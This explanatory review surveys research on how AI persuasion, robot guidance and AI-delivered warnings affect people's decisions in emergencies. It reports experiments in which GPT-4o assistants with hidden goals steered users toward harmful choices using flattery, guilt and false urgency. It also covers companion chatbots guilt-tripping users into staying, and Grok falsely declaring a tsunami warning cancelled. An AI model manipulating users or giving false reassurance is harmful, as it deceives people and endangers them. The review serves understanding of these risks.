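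*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people. Half made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each person worked through three imaginary scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a probable scam, a product over the buyer's budget, or a cheap device with an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to an emotional problem were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

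Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The assistant was one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user to one particular harmful option, which earned it the most points, while the good option earned none. The third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological strategies, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

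| Share of decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures. These are from its detailed results.)

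A move from one harmful option to another counts as a harmful shift, so not all of the 61.4% abandoned a good choice. The share of decisions that ended with the good option, whether people switched to it or stayed with it, may be a more useful measure. In the financial scenarios, that share was about 48% with the neutral assistant and about 15% with the assistant that had a hidden goal. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 66% and 37%.

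The percentages are calculated as if each person's three decisions came from three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But Sabour and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for this, and the hidden goal still had a large effect in both kinds of scenario.

Adding the list of strategies to the hidden goal did not measurably increase the harmful shifts, but it may have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29% of those who talked to the assistant with strategies later mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. The groups were too small to be sure of the difference. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 10% and 8%. Most users of each of the three versions called it helpful.

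Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, even without sophisticated tactics. That goes a bit too far, because even the version without the list had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The researchers report tactics only for the version with the list, so the other version may have used much the same ones on its own.

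When the assistant had the list, its most common tactic was to attach good feelings to the harmful option, which it did in 30% of its financial replies and 46% of its emotional ones. It used guilt in 2% and 5%. The list had no separate category for fear, the emotion that matters most in a flood, so the experiment reveals little about it.

### What emotion adds to information

Neither experiment isolates the effect of emotional framing. Akbulut and colleagues changed several kinds of cue at once. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the assistants with hidden goals differed from the neutral one in both what they recommended and how they recommended it. A clean test would give two groups the same facts and recommendation, and add an emotional appeal for only one.

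In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to chat for three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbots differed in whether they used statistics or emotional stories, sounded hopeful or bleak, and sounded authoritative or submissive. Participants then divided an imaginary €10 between this charity and one they already liked. The chatbot's overall personality had no clear effect on how they split the money.

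This is weaker evidence against emotional appeals than it looks. The study had only about 45 people per chatbot, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. It also didn't clearly separate reason from emotion. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a bleak, statistics-based chatbot recognised its approach as rational, apparently because grim numbers come across as emotional.

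The chatbots' pessimism may have had some effect of its own. People who talked to the pessimistic chatbots felt worse and found them less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more. If this result holds up, disliking a frightening chatbot may not protect people from its influence.

Emotional writing can also change feelings without changing behaviour. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised climate messages that an AI had written as letters from the future. The letters increased empathy but didn't consistently change what parents did.

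Other studies are more favourable to emotional appeals, but don't isolate the effect of emotional tone. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, messages that ChatGPT wrote using threat or humour raised more fear than a neutral message, and readers judged them more effective but also more threatening to their freedom. The neutral message was about how tobacco plants grow, so the other messages differed from it in health information as well as emotional tone, and either could explain the result.

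*A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* found that readers rated GPT's messages as more persuasive than human ones when they dealt with stigma, side effects or conformity, and less persuasive when they explained how convenient vaccination was. This suggests that an AI may be relatively good at writing emotional or social appeals. The study didn't compare types of appeal with each other, so it doesn't show that emotional or social appeals are more persuasive than practical information. Both studies also measured readers' opinions of the messages, not the messages' effect on behavior.

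The clearest effects on behaviour come from chatbots that try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found emotional pressure in 37% of the replies that popular companion apps gave when a user said goodbye. They then tested five kinds of pressure on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. They stayed for 98 seconds when the chatbot hinted that it had more to tell them, and for 42 seconds when it implied that leaving would hurt it.

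Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger helped explain why people answered the pushier messages. Guilt explained none of the effects. So the most successful tactic was, in effect, a promise of information. Most of the people who kept writing also repeated that they wanted to go, so the pressure delayed them more than it persuaded them. But delay can be dangerous in a flood, and someone who believes their assistant is about to reveal something important has good reason to wait.

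The failure of guilt may not carry over to the five neighbours either. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to be weak because people feel little obligation to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. But the neighbours have obligations to each other and to the rescuers, and none of these experiments tests an AI that appeals to obligations from real relationships.

Research on human-written messages hasn't settled whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute. Critics argue that frightening people makes them defensive and rarely works, while supporters see benefits for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Emotion in a message is also not a sign of bad intent. According to *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication and Emotional Appeals*, messages during the COVID-19 pandemic used hope, fear and guilt, and hope can be empowering when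 it comes with advice that people can act on.

Researchers may not be able to find an AI message without emotion to use as a comparison. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that LLMs lean towards rational persuasion by default but mix in some negative emotion, such as anger and sadness.

On this evidence, emotional framing changes how people feel more reliably than what they choose, and adding it to a persuasive AI seems to increase persuasion little on average. That may not hold in the flood, where the danger is real and the facts are few. A broadcast that describes the water at length but skips over the road works by directing listeners' attention rather than by making them more emotional overall. An experiment that compares an "emotional" message with a "rational" one could miss this effect.

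### From one listener to five

Everyone in these experiments decided alone, but the majority formula gives a first estimate of the effect on a group, using the share of people who changed sides in the policy studies. Suppose that five people all start out opposed to leaving, that each hears the case for leaving separately, and that they then vote without discussing it. If each has a 31% chance of changing sides, as with the cards, a majority will vote to leave 18% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, as with the AI that used manipulative cues, that rises to 48%, so the AI's 18-point advantage with individuals becomes a 30-point advantage with the group.

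Discussion could reduce that advantage, because only one person has to spot the manipulation and warn the others. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 29% of people noticed a hidden motive in the assistant with strategies. If five people each independently had that chance of noticing, at least one would notice about 82% of the time. At the 10% rate from the emotional scenarios, the figure falls to about 41%.

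Those figures are probably optimistic. The participants mentioned their suspicions after the experiment, when they had already made their choices, and people who hear the same broadcast may well miss the same things. Anyone who does notice also has to speak up, and risks looking like a bad neighbour if the message has just said that decent neighbours leave early.

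## Whether people follow a machine in an emergency

In the experiments so far, an AI had to change people's minds by talking to them, but people in an emergency may follow a machine's directions without being persuaded. They may do so because it seems able to guide them out, because somebody evidently put it there to help, or because nobody else is telling them what to do. Researchers call it overtrust when people rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. The five people in the flooded building could overtrust their radio without finding its messages especially convincing.

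### The robot in the smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered it. There, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. None of them knew the real purpose of the experiment.

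While the door was shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit red, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half of them had already seen it perform badly. It had led those 13 into the wrong room and circled twice on the way to the right one.

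The other 16 took part in smaller tests of a less reliable robot. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it made an obvious mistake during the emergency, such as pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must therefore have been among these 16.

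Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost, as they had in earlier computer simulations. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers suspected the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have realised they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

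The last of these is a serious possibility. The volunteers had come to take part in a study with a robot and had already followed it once that day because an experimenter asked them to. They may have thought following it again was the next part of the task.

### Later evacuations

People kept following robots in later staged emergencies. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant exit they didn't know well, and about 95% followed. Some people were alone and others were in groups, but the overall figure doesn't show whether groups behaved differently.

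The same team describes one condition more fully in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023). Fourteen people each sat alone reading a paper, expecting questions about it. After four minutes the alarm sounded, and the robot turned to the door and gestured towards it. It then headed for the more distant of two marked exits, and 12 of the 14 followed. But this robot hadn't got lost beforehand, and its exit was a real one, so following it only meant a longer walk. The result is therefore good evidence that people comply with a robot but weak evidence that they trust one too much.

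*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered virtual-reality version of the experiment. Its results closely matched those of the physical version on which exit people chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot. This suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from virtual evacuations. But people wearing a headset know that the building isn't on fire. If they follow a robot just as readily, fear of real danger may explain little of the compliance in either version.

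Other results have been less favourable to robots. Alan Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment and most of the later ones, reviewed the field in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). He knew of only one other team that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees, and that robot influenced about 12% of them. His own laboratory had tried to confirm its simulation results with physical robots and got "mixed results".

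One of those simulations, from Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), helps to show when people ignore a robot. On their computers, 480 people followed a robot through a virtual office and then had 40 seconds to escape. In some conditions one robot led the way to an exit, and in others a chain of stationary robots pointed to it. Some people had earlier seen the robot take a pointless figure-of-eight detour, and some saw a crowd run the other way when the emergency began. Each of the eight conditions had about 60 people.

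| Robot | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Stationary, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Stationary, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The earlier mistake lowered the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, and by 33 points when there was one. People seem to have tolerated an unreliable guide more when they saw no other way to go. This may help explain why mistakes made so little difference in 2016, when the volunteers had no crowd to follow.

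The low figures for stationary robots may not apply to real buildings. In the 2023 experiment, people evacuated faster when several robots shared the guiding, and hardly anyone refused to follow. A robot can also draw some people away from a crowd by explaining its directions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in another simulation that people were more likely to follow a robot that did this.

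### Worthless advice about life and death

People may be right to follow a robot that points to a working exit. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied unwarranted trust by making a machine's advice random. One experiment had 135 students in a laboratory, and another had 423 people online.

Each participant played the operator of an armed drone at 12 locations. At each location, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including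 children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of who was right. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether their answers were correct.

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
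| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by about 18 points in the laboratory and 24 online. People almost always kept their answers when it agreed, so the loss over all 12 decisions was probably about half as large.

Participants would have found it very hard to tell that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so because it disagreed half the time. A robot exactly as accurate as the students, about 72%, that made its mistakes independently of theirs would have disagreed with them whenever exactly one of the two was wrong, which is 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40% of the time. That is about five disagreements in 12 decisions, and the random robot produced six, a difference too small for any participant to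 tell the two robots apart.

People were mistaken to trust the machine's random advice, but they had little evidence that it was unreliable. The experiments also didn't include a human adviser who gave equally random advice, so they can't show whether people defer more to machines than to other people.

In a task closer to a real rescue, Grace, Son and colleagues had 25 people with no first-aid training try to control bleeding on a specialised mannequin, with ChatGPT-3 acting as an automated 9-1-1 call taker. They followed instructions that were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and responded passively to the AI's commands and questions. The study is small and the model is old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems. But people could still be passive with a better model, because someone who has never treated a serious wound can't easily recognise a bad instruction.

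### Professionals who hesitated

Military and policy professionals reacted very differently in two large crisis simulations that Christopher Whyte, a homeland security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran for an article called "Bolts from the blue". Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision aid, and some worked with an AI that had authority to make decisions itself. According to the university's Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, those who had AI as an aid behaved much as professionals usually do in a crisis. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence.

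In a separate simulation, Whyte made AI the attacker. Nearly 700 emergency management and homeland security workers in the US, the UK, Germany and Slovenia responded to a foreign government interfering in an election. They faced human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or a campaign run by a "strategic" AI program. The VCU Wilder School reports that those facing the AI-run campaign doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the AI-run campaign.

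A small group did the opposite, taking risks and acting against their training. They believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely. *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025) describes a similar split among national security decision-makers from across the United States. Most became less assertive when AI was shaping events, and how much less depended on their training. Those who saw AI as a full replacement for their work did not, and education did little to make them more prudent.

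The attack simulation suggests that people's general beliefs about AI can affect how they act in a crisis, even when they have the same training. It can't show whether people follow an AI adviser, because the AI in the simulation was the enemy.

### Why students follow and professionals hesitate

Part of the difference is in what the researchers measured. The robot experiments measured whether people go where a machine points, while Whyte looked at how professionals manage a crisis. If an AI with decision authority can act without approval, an official who hesitates may be letting its decision stand rather than resisting it.

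A machine that only advises may also attract less suspicion than one in command. Holbrook and colleagues' robot told participants that the decisions were theirs, and they still deferred to it in most disagreements. Whyte's professionals became wary when the AI had authority, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Someone following a robot down a corridor doesn't face that question in the same way. If this is right, calling the radio system in the flood "advisory" could make it more influential, because listeners would feel they were still in control.

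The participants' training also differed, but none of these experiments compared how professionals and novices responded to the same machine. Familiarity with the situation seems to matter. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people tried to escape twice from a simulated school fire, each time by a different route. They could earn money by collecting objects on the way but lost it if they weren't out within three minutes. One robot kept heading for the exit, and the other waited until the person was ready. On the first attempt, the robot that led was more effective, though only 10% of people got out in time. On the second, 85% did, and the robot that led no longer had a clear advantage.

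People still changed most of the answers the robot disagreed with when Holbrook and colleagues let them take as long as they liked over each first answer, unlike in 2016, when the smoke and alarm left little time to think. Committing to an answer first didn't protect people much either, although it had cut errors sharply in Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment. Lines are easy to judge, but the drone task left people unsure of their own memory. In the laboratory, those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

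Extra time probably helps most when people can use it to get more information. Whyte's professionals could ask for more intelligence, while the drone operators had nothing more to look at. In the flood, ten more minutes would help the five people more if one of them could go and check the road.

A robot's physical presence seems to matter less than one might expect. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, half the students sat near a life-sized robot and half saw it projected at the same size, and both versions had about the same influence. Online, people changed their answers 68% of the time for a humanoid that talked, 69% for a talking machine with no human shape, and 65% for the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers also found that people conformed more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text.

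A human shape may matter more when a robot is leading people through danger. In virtual-reality emergencies at Holbrook's laboratory, people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. But the drone results suggest that the radio in the flooded building could influence people considerably without a body, because it has a voice and a role that people recognise.

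### Competence, deference or no alternative

People might follow a machine because they believe it is competent, because they defer to whoever installed it, or because they have no alternative. If they believe it is competent, they should follow it less after seeing it fail. If they are deferring to a university, a landlord or a fire service, the machine's mistakes should matter less than who installed it. If they have no alternative, they should follow it less once another option appears, even if the machine hasn't changed.

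Holbrook and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether a robot's perceived competence affects how much people follow it. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. In the online experiment, people rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. However, they gave these ratings at the end, so changing their answers may have led them to rate the robot more highly. Nayyar and Wagner avoided this problem by varying the robot's performance, and people followed it less after the detour. The 2016 result conflicts with this, although the volunteers could reasonably have thought that a robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room would still know the fire exits.

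Deference is much harder to establish, because the robot in the experiments always belonged to the researchers. A proper test would give two groups the same robot with the same record, but tell one group that the fire service had installed it and the other that it was a student project. The effect of deference matters for design because Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures. Those features would presumably also make people more likely to follow a robot with an out-of-date map to a blocked exit.

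Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot first shows the participant around a university building, encourages them to explore wherever they like and lets them choose the way out. The robot explains that they can leave by any exit they see. These steps make it harder to argue that people followed the robot only because they thought the experiment required it.

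In the next building, the robot gets lost twice, and then a shooting begins. It tells the participant to hide and later tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the shooter, away from closer exits that other people are using to escape. In a comparison condition, the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, which shows how many people would hide or miss the exits without advice. The laboratory reports that in one of its studies, more than half of participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay. Interpreting that result needs a similar comparison, but the *How I AI* account doesn't include the number who would have stayed anyway. Even with that number, it would be unclear whether people trusted the robot itself or the university behind it.

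Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, in which a crowd ran the other way, is the best test of whether people follow a machine for lack of an alternative. The crowd had a large effect on whether people followed the robot, but it both showed them another route and suggested that the robot was wrong. A study could separate these two influences by opening a second exit without showing anyone using it. The first-aid study can't test this explanation, because its participants had no training and only one source of instructions.

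In the flood, the best response would depend on why the five people follow the radio. If they think it is competent, hearing that it got yesterday's river level wrong should make them more careful. If they follow it because it uses an official channel, that news may change little, and they would need to know who runs the system. If they have nothing else to go on, it may help most for the neighbour who saw water over the culvert to speak up.

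## Warnings and broadcasts delivered by AI

Some emergency managers, the officials who run disaster response, already use chatbots to write public warnings. Most of their agencies forbid it, but according to Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, experts think the practice is common. The appeal is that AI can quickly improve a flawed alert. When the San Juan River flooded, a county in New Mexico sent an alert that misspelled "breached" and left out who was sending it, where the water was rising and who had to leave. Software from a start-up called EM1 rewrote it in seconds and added the missing parts, with blanks to fill in for the location and the evacuation area.

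The model sensibly left blanks for the facts it didn't have. Other chatbots, or people in a hurry, may fill them in wrongly. In October 2026, a local emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds to the coast. Because it came from an official, the people who saw it had little reason to doubt it.

### Trust in an AI source

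People may trust a disaster warning less if they know an AI is delivering it. The closest evidence is *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, which reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI ones. When both sources gave the same warning, participants trusted it more and were more inclined to protect themselves.

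When the two sources conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning. The researchers attribute this partly to anticipated regret, or how people expect to feel if they ignore a warning that proves right. So an AI that exaggerates a danger might influence people even if they trust it less than the government, while an official warning could override an AI's false reassurance. But the five people have only one station, so they have no second warning to compare. They also face danger whether they stay or leave, and a more alarming message about the water could send them onto a flooded road.

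People may also forgive a human's mistake more readily than an AI's. Researchers designed an experiment to test this with 420 people from a densely populated, disaster-prone area. In a simulated social media feed, each participant would see a hurricane alert telling them to evacuate to a particular shelter. The alert would name either an AI or a human as its source and give either the correct shelter address and route or wrong ones.

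Crossing the two factors lets researchers separate a general distrust of AI from a harsher reaction to its mistakes. For example, if a mistake lowered trust in the human source from 70 to 60 and trust in the AI from 65 to 45 (invented figures), the extra penalty for the AI would be 10 points. In their July 2025 conference abstract, the researchers predict such a penalty but report no results on trust, credibility or willingness to comply. The design uses an error that local people would easily recognise, so it can test how people react to a mistake they notice, but the five people in the building are in most danger from a mistake they don't notice.

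In an older experiment, college students responded to a short newscast about preparing for severe weather, presented by either a human or an AI voice. *Man vs. Machine*, the University of Florida's summary of a 2022 paper by Jihyun Kim, Kun Xu and Kelly Merrill, reports that the students rated both highly for credibility, and the human higher, but that the two newscasts had about the same influence on their intentions to seek information and to act. Perhaps advice on preparing for a storm is so familiar that it hardly matters who gives it. But a claim that one road is safe and another isn't depends much more on trusting the speaker.

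Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises*, funded by Penn State's Page Center, surveyed the public and crisis communication professionals in the United States and the UK. Members of the public put more trust in messages that disclosed AI had helped create them, especially if the messages also mentioned human oversight. In the UK, people who trusted AI more also trusted the organisation using it more. In the US, they were more willing to pass on its messages.

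Cheng's summary doesn't give sample sizes or effect sizes, and the surveys didn't measure what people do in an emergency. If the finding is right, though, a line such as "a human expert has checked this message" could make people trust a bad warning more. The added trust is justified only if the check is sound, and disaster experts told Grist that an inexperienced manager rushing out an alert won't know how to evaluate a chatbot's work.

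### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

Most listeners probably couldn't tell that the radio voice was synthetic without disclosure. Radio Ink's *Study* describes a blind test of 1,326 weekly radio listeners, aged 18 to 45, which the research firm Crowd React Media ran in May and June 2026. Half heard a professional voice actor read two short scripts, and half heard an AI voice read the same ones. Of those who heard the actor, 59% thought the voice was human, as did 55% of those who heard the AI.

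Listeners were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance, assuming everyone else in the AI group correctly identified the voice as an AI. The two voices also scored about the same on credibility and authenticity. But one script promoted a gas card giveaway and the other reminded people about Mother's Day, so listeners had little reason to pay close attention. People might notice more in a voice telling them to leave their home, or less if they were frightened and the reception was poor.

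The researchers then told listeners which kind of voice they had heard. Among those who had heard the AI, 25% now felt more favourable towards the clip and 20% less. Among those who had heard the actor, the figures were 48% and 4%. Some of the AI group felt deceived, and one wrote that the station seemed to be lying to its listeners. Mario Maniewicz, director of the radio bureau at the UN's International Telecommunication Union, similarly warns in *Broadcast radio in the age of AI* that undisclosed AI presenters can quickly erode a broadcaster's credibility. The blind test supports this warning only for a minority of listeners.

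People can sound more hostile to AI voices when researchers ask about them in the abstract. Radio Ink's *World Radio Day Highlights Radio's Human Edge Over AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 47% of respondents said they would be less likely to keep listening to a favourite podcast if it used AI voices. But podcast listeners can easily find something else to play, whereas the five people in the building could leave the radio on even if they intensely disliked the voice.

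### AI models in charge of a radio station

Officials can control a synthetic voice reading a script they have approved much more easily than a model that decides for itself what to broadcast. In December 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run real businesses, gave four models a radio station each. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the first six months. The models chose the music, planned the shows, searched the web for news and answered listeners' calls. Each started with $20 and instructions to develop a radio personality and make a profit. The instructions also included the line "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

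Google's Gemini 3 Pro began as a warm and natural host. Within 96 hours it was running out of material and began describing historical tragedies, following each with an ironic choice of song. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone in East Pakistan, which had a 33-foot storm surge and killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played the party song "Timber". The model's reasoning shows that it picked the song because it is about something falling down.

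A later model, Gemini 3 Flash, took over the station and filled its broadcasts with corporate jargon. By mid-January it was using the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February, roughly 99% of its commentary followed the same template.

The repetition could be more dangerous than the tasteless song for people relying on the station in a flood. A cheerful song after a report of mass death would at least alert listeners that something was wrong with the station. But if every announcement has the same structure and assertive phrases, they may miss the one in which the river forecast changes. The repetition also took weeks to develop, so a short test before launch might not reveal it.

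The experiment provides evidence about how models behave on air, but it didn't measure what listeners believed or decided. The disasters were also long past, and Andon Labs had asked the models to entertain and make money. A model with strict instructions to read out official bulletins might have behaved quite differently.

### False information during an emergency

In July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm and kept it in force until after 10:30 pm. That evening Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told a user that officials had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm and that Hawaii was safe. The waves hadn't yet arrived at 3:23 pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) adds that four minutes after making this claim, Grok correctly told someone else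 that evacuations were under way. Users reported similar errors in the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

The tsunami passed without major damage. Screenshots show that people saw the false claim, but there is no documented case of anyone staying on the coast because of it.

One case also can't show how often this kind of error happens. To measure that, Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, recorded real alerts from the US National Weather Service and replayed them to a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only some versions of the assistant could see the alerts. Fadurudeen read every response in the 69 cases with an active alert and counted those that described calm conditions or no immediate threat. Another 32 cases had no alert, to test whether the assistant would invent a danger.

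| Version of the assistant | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sees alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Sees alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 87.5% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 96.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 100% |

(Three calls to the full version failed. "Some alarm" means any severity rating above "none", even a minor one.)

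Access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance, but the model needed careful instructions to stop it from raising the alarm on quiet days. When the model lacked access, telling it to admit that it couldn't see live alerts didn't reduce false reassurance. The model admitted this in only 12 of 69 responses, and false reassurance rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a model to disclose its own limits.

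The figures are less certain than they look in the table. Fadurudeen built the assistant, judged the responses alone, and settled on the final categories after a first round of judging. In that round, 6 of the full version's 66 responses counted as false reassurance. The computer that recorded the alerts was also asleep 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. It recorded no alerts at the most extreme level.

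Fadurudeen also found the opposite error. Ten apparent tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were official test messages, and the assistant had no filter to keep it from presenting tests as real warnings. If the radio system in the flood had the same fault, a test message could send the five people out into the dark.

None of this shows how people respond to a false message, and sometimes they do very little. FOX 17's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns* describes a fake picture of a bridge collapse in Wyoming, Michigan, that people shared more than a thousand times. Police said it didn't lead to a large number of emergency calls.

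KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that a caller with an AI-generated voice made a hoax bomb threat against Wheatland Union High School in California in August 2026. Police responded overnight and the school cancelled classes, but the AI voice may have added little, because police also respond to bomb threats from ordinary human voices. Measuring the voice's effect would require comparing how often dispatchers believe human and synthetic callers making the same threat.

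### What a shared channel adds

A broadcast could affect a group differently from a private message because it reaches everyone at once, its format can make it seem official, and listeners can't question it. People who hear it together also gain common knowledge, meaning each of them knows the message, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know this too.

Official emergency alerts are easy to imitate. Radio Ink's *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (2026) reports that in late 2025, hackers broke into stations' emergency alert equipment and put fake alert tones and obscene language into live broadcasts in Texas and Virginia. The obscenities presumably revealed the hoax, which a calm synthetic voice would not do. Researchers have also made phones display forged emergency alerts as if they were genuine, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing can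 masquerade as emergency alerts for disasters, researchers warn* (2026).

A trusted channel can also pass on something false by mistake. After two trains collided in Spain in January 2026, the website of the broadcaster Cadena SER showed an AI-generated picture of the wreck for several minutes before removing it and apologising. La Voz de Galicia's *Las redes se llenan de falsas imágenes creadas con inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that the picture had the watermark of Google's Gemini and showed misshapen fire engines. Readers who would have doubted the picture on social media may well have trusted it on the broadcaster's site. These cases don't measure how much the format adds. The Chinese experiments come closer because they compared government and AI sources, but a test of the format itself would present the same words from the same source with and without the official tones.

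An error in a broadcast reaches everyone at once. Suppose the five people each ask a separate assistant that can't see official alerts, and each assistant has a 38% chance of giving false reassurance, as in Fadurudeen's test with neutral instructions. If the errors are independent, the majority formula gives a 28% chance that at least three people hear false reassurance, and the chance that all five do is below 1%. If they all relied on a single broadcast that failed equally often, all five would hear false reassurance 38% of the time.

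Separate assistants also make it more likely that the group will notice a problem. If two people's phones warn of a flood and three people's don't, someone will probably ask why. However, assistants that run on the same model and lack the same data may well make the same mistake, and then five private answers are little better than one broadcast. Grok's two contradictory answers about Hawaii suggest that assistants running on the same model won't always make the same mistake.

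Researchers have partly tested what happens when listeners can't reply. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, a written message from an AI was less persuasive than a conversation with it. But a conversation also lets people question a warning, for example by asking when a road was last checked, and the study didn't test whether such questions help people catch mistakes.

Common knowledge matters most when people want to act together. Suppose one of the five would leave only if the others came too. If she got an alert on her phone, she would have to find out whether the others had seen it and taken it seriously. If they all heard a broadcast, she would know they had the same information, and they would know she did. This can help a group leave quickly, but it can also make it harder to stay behind, because nobody can claim to have missed the message.

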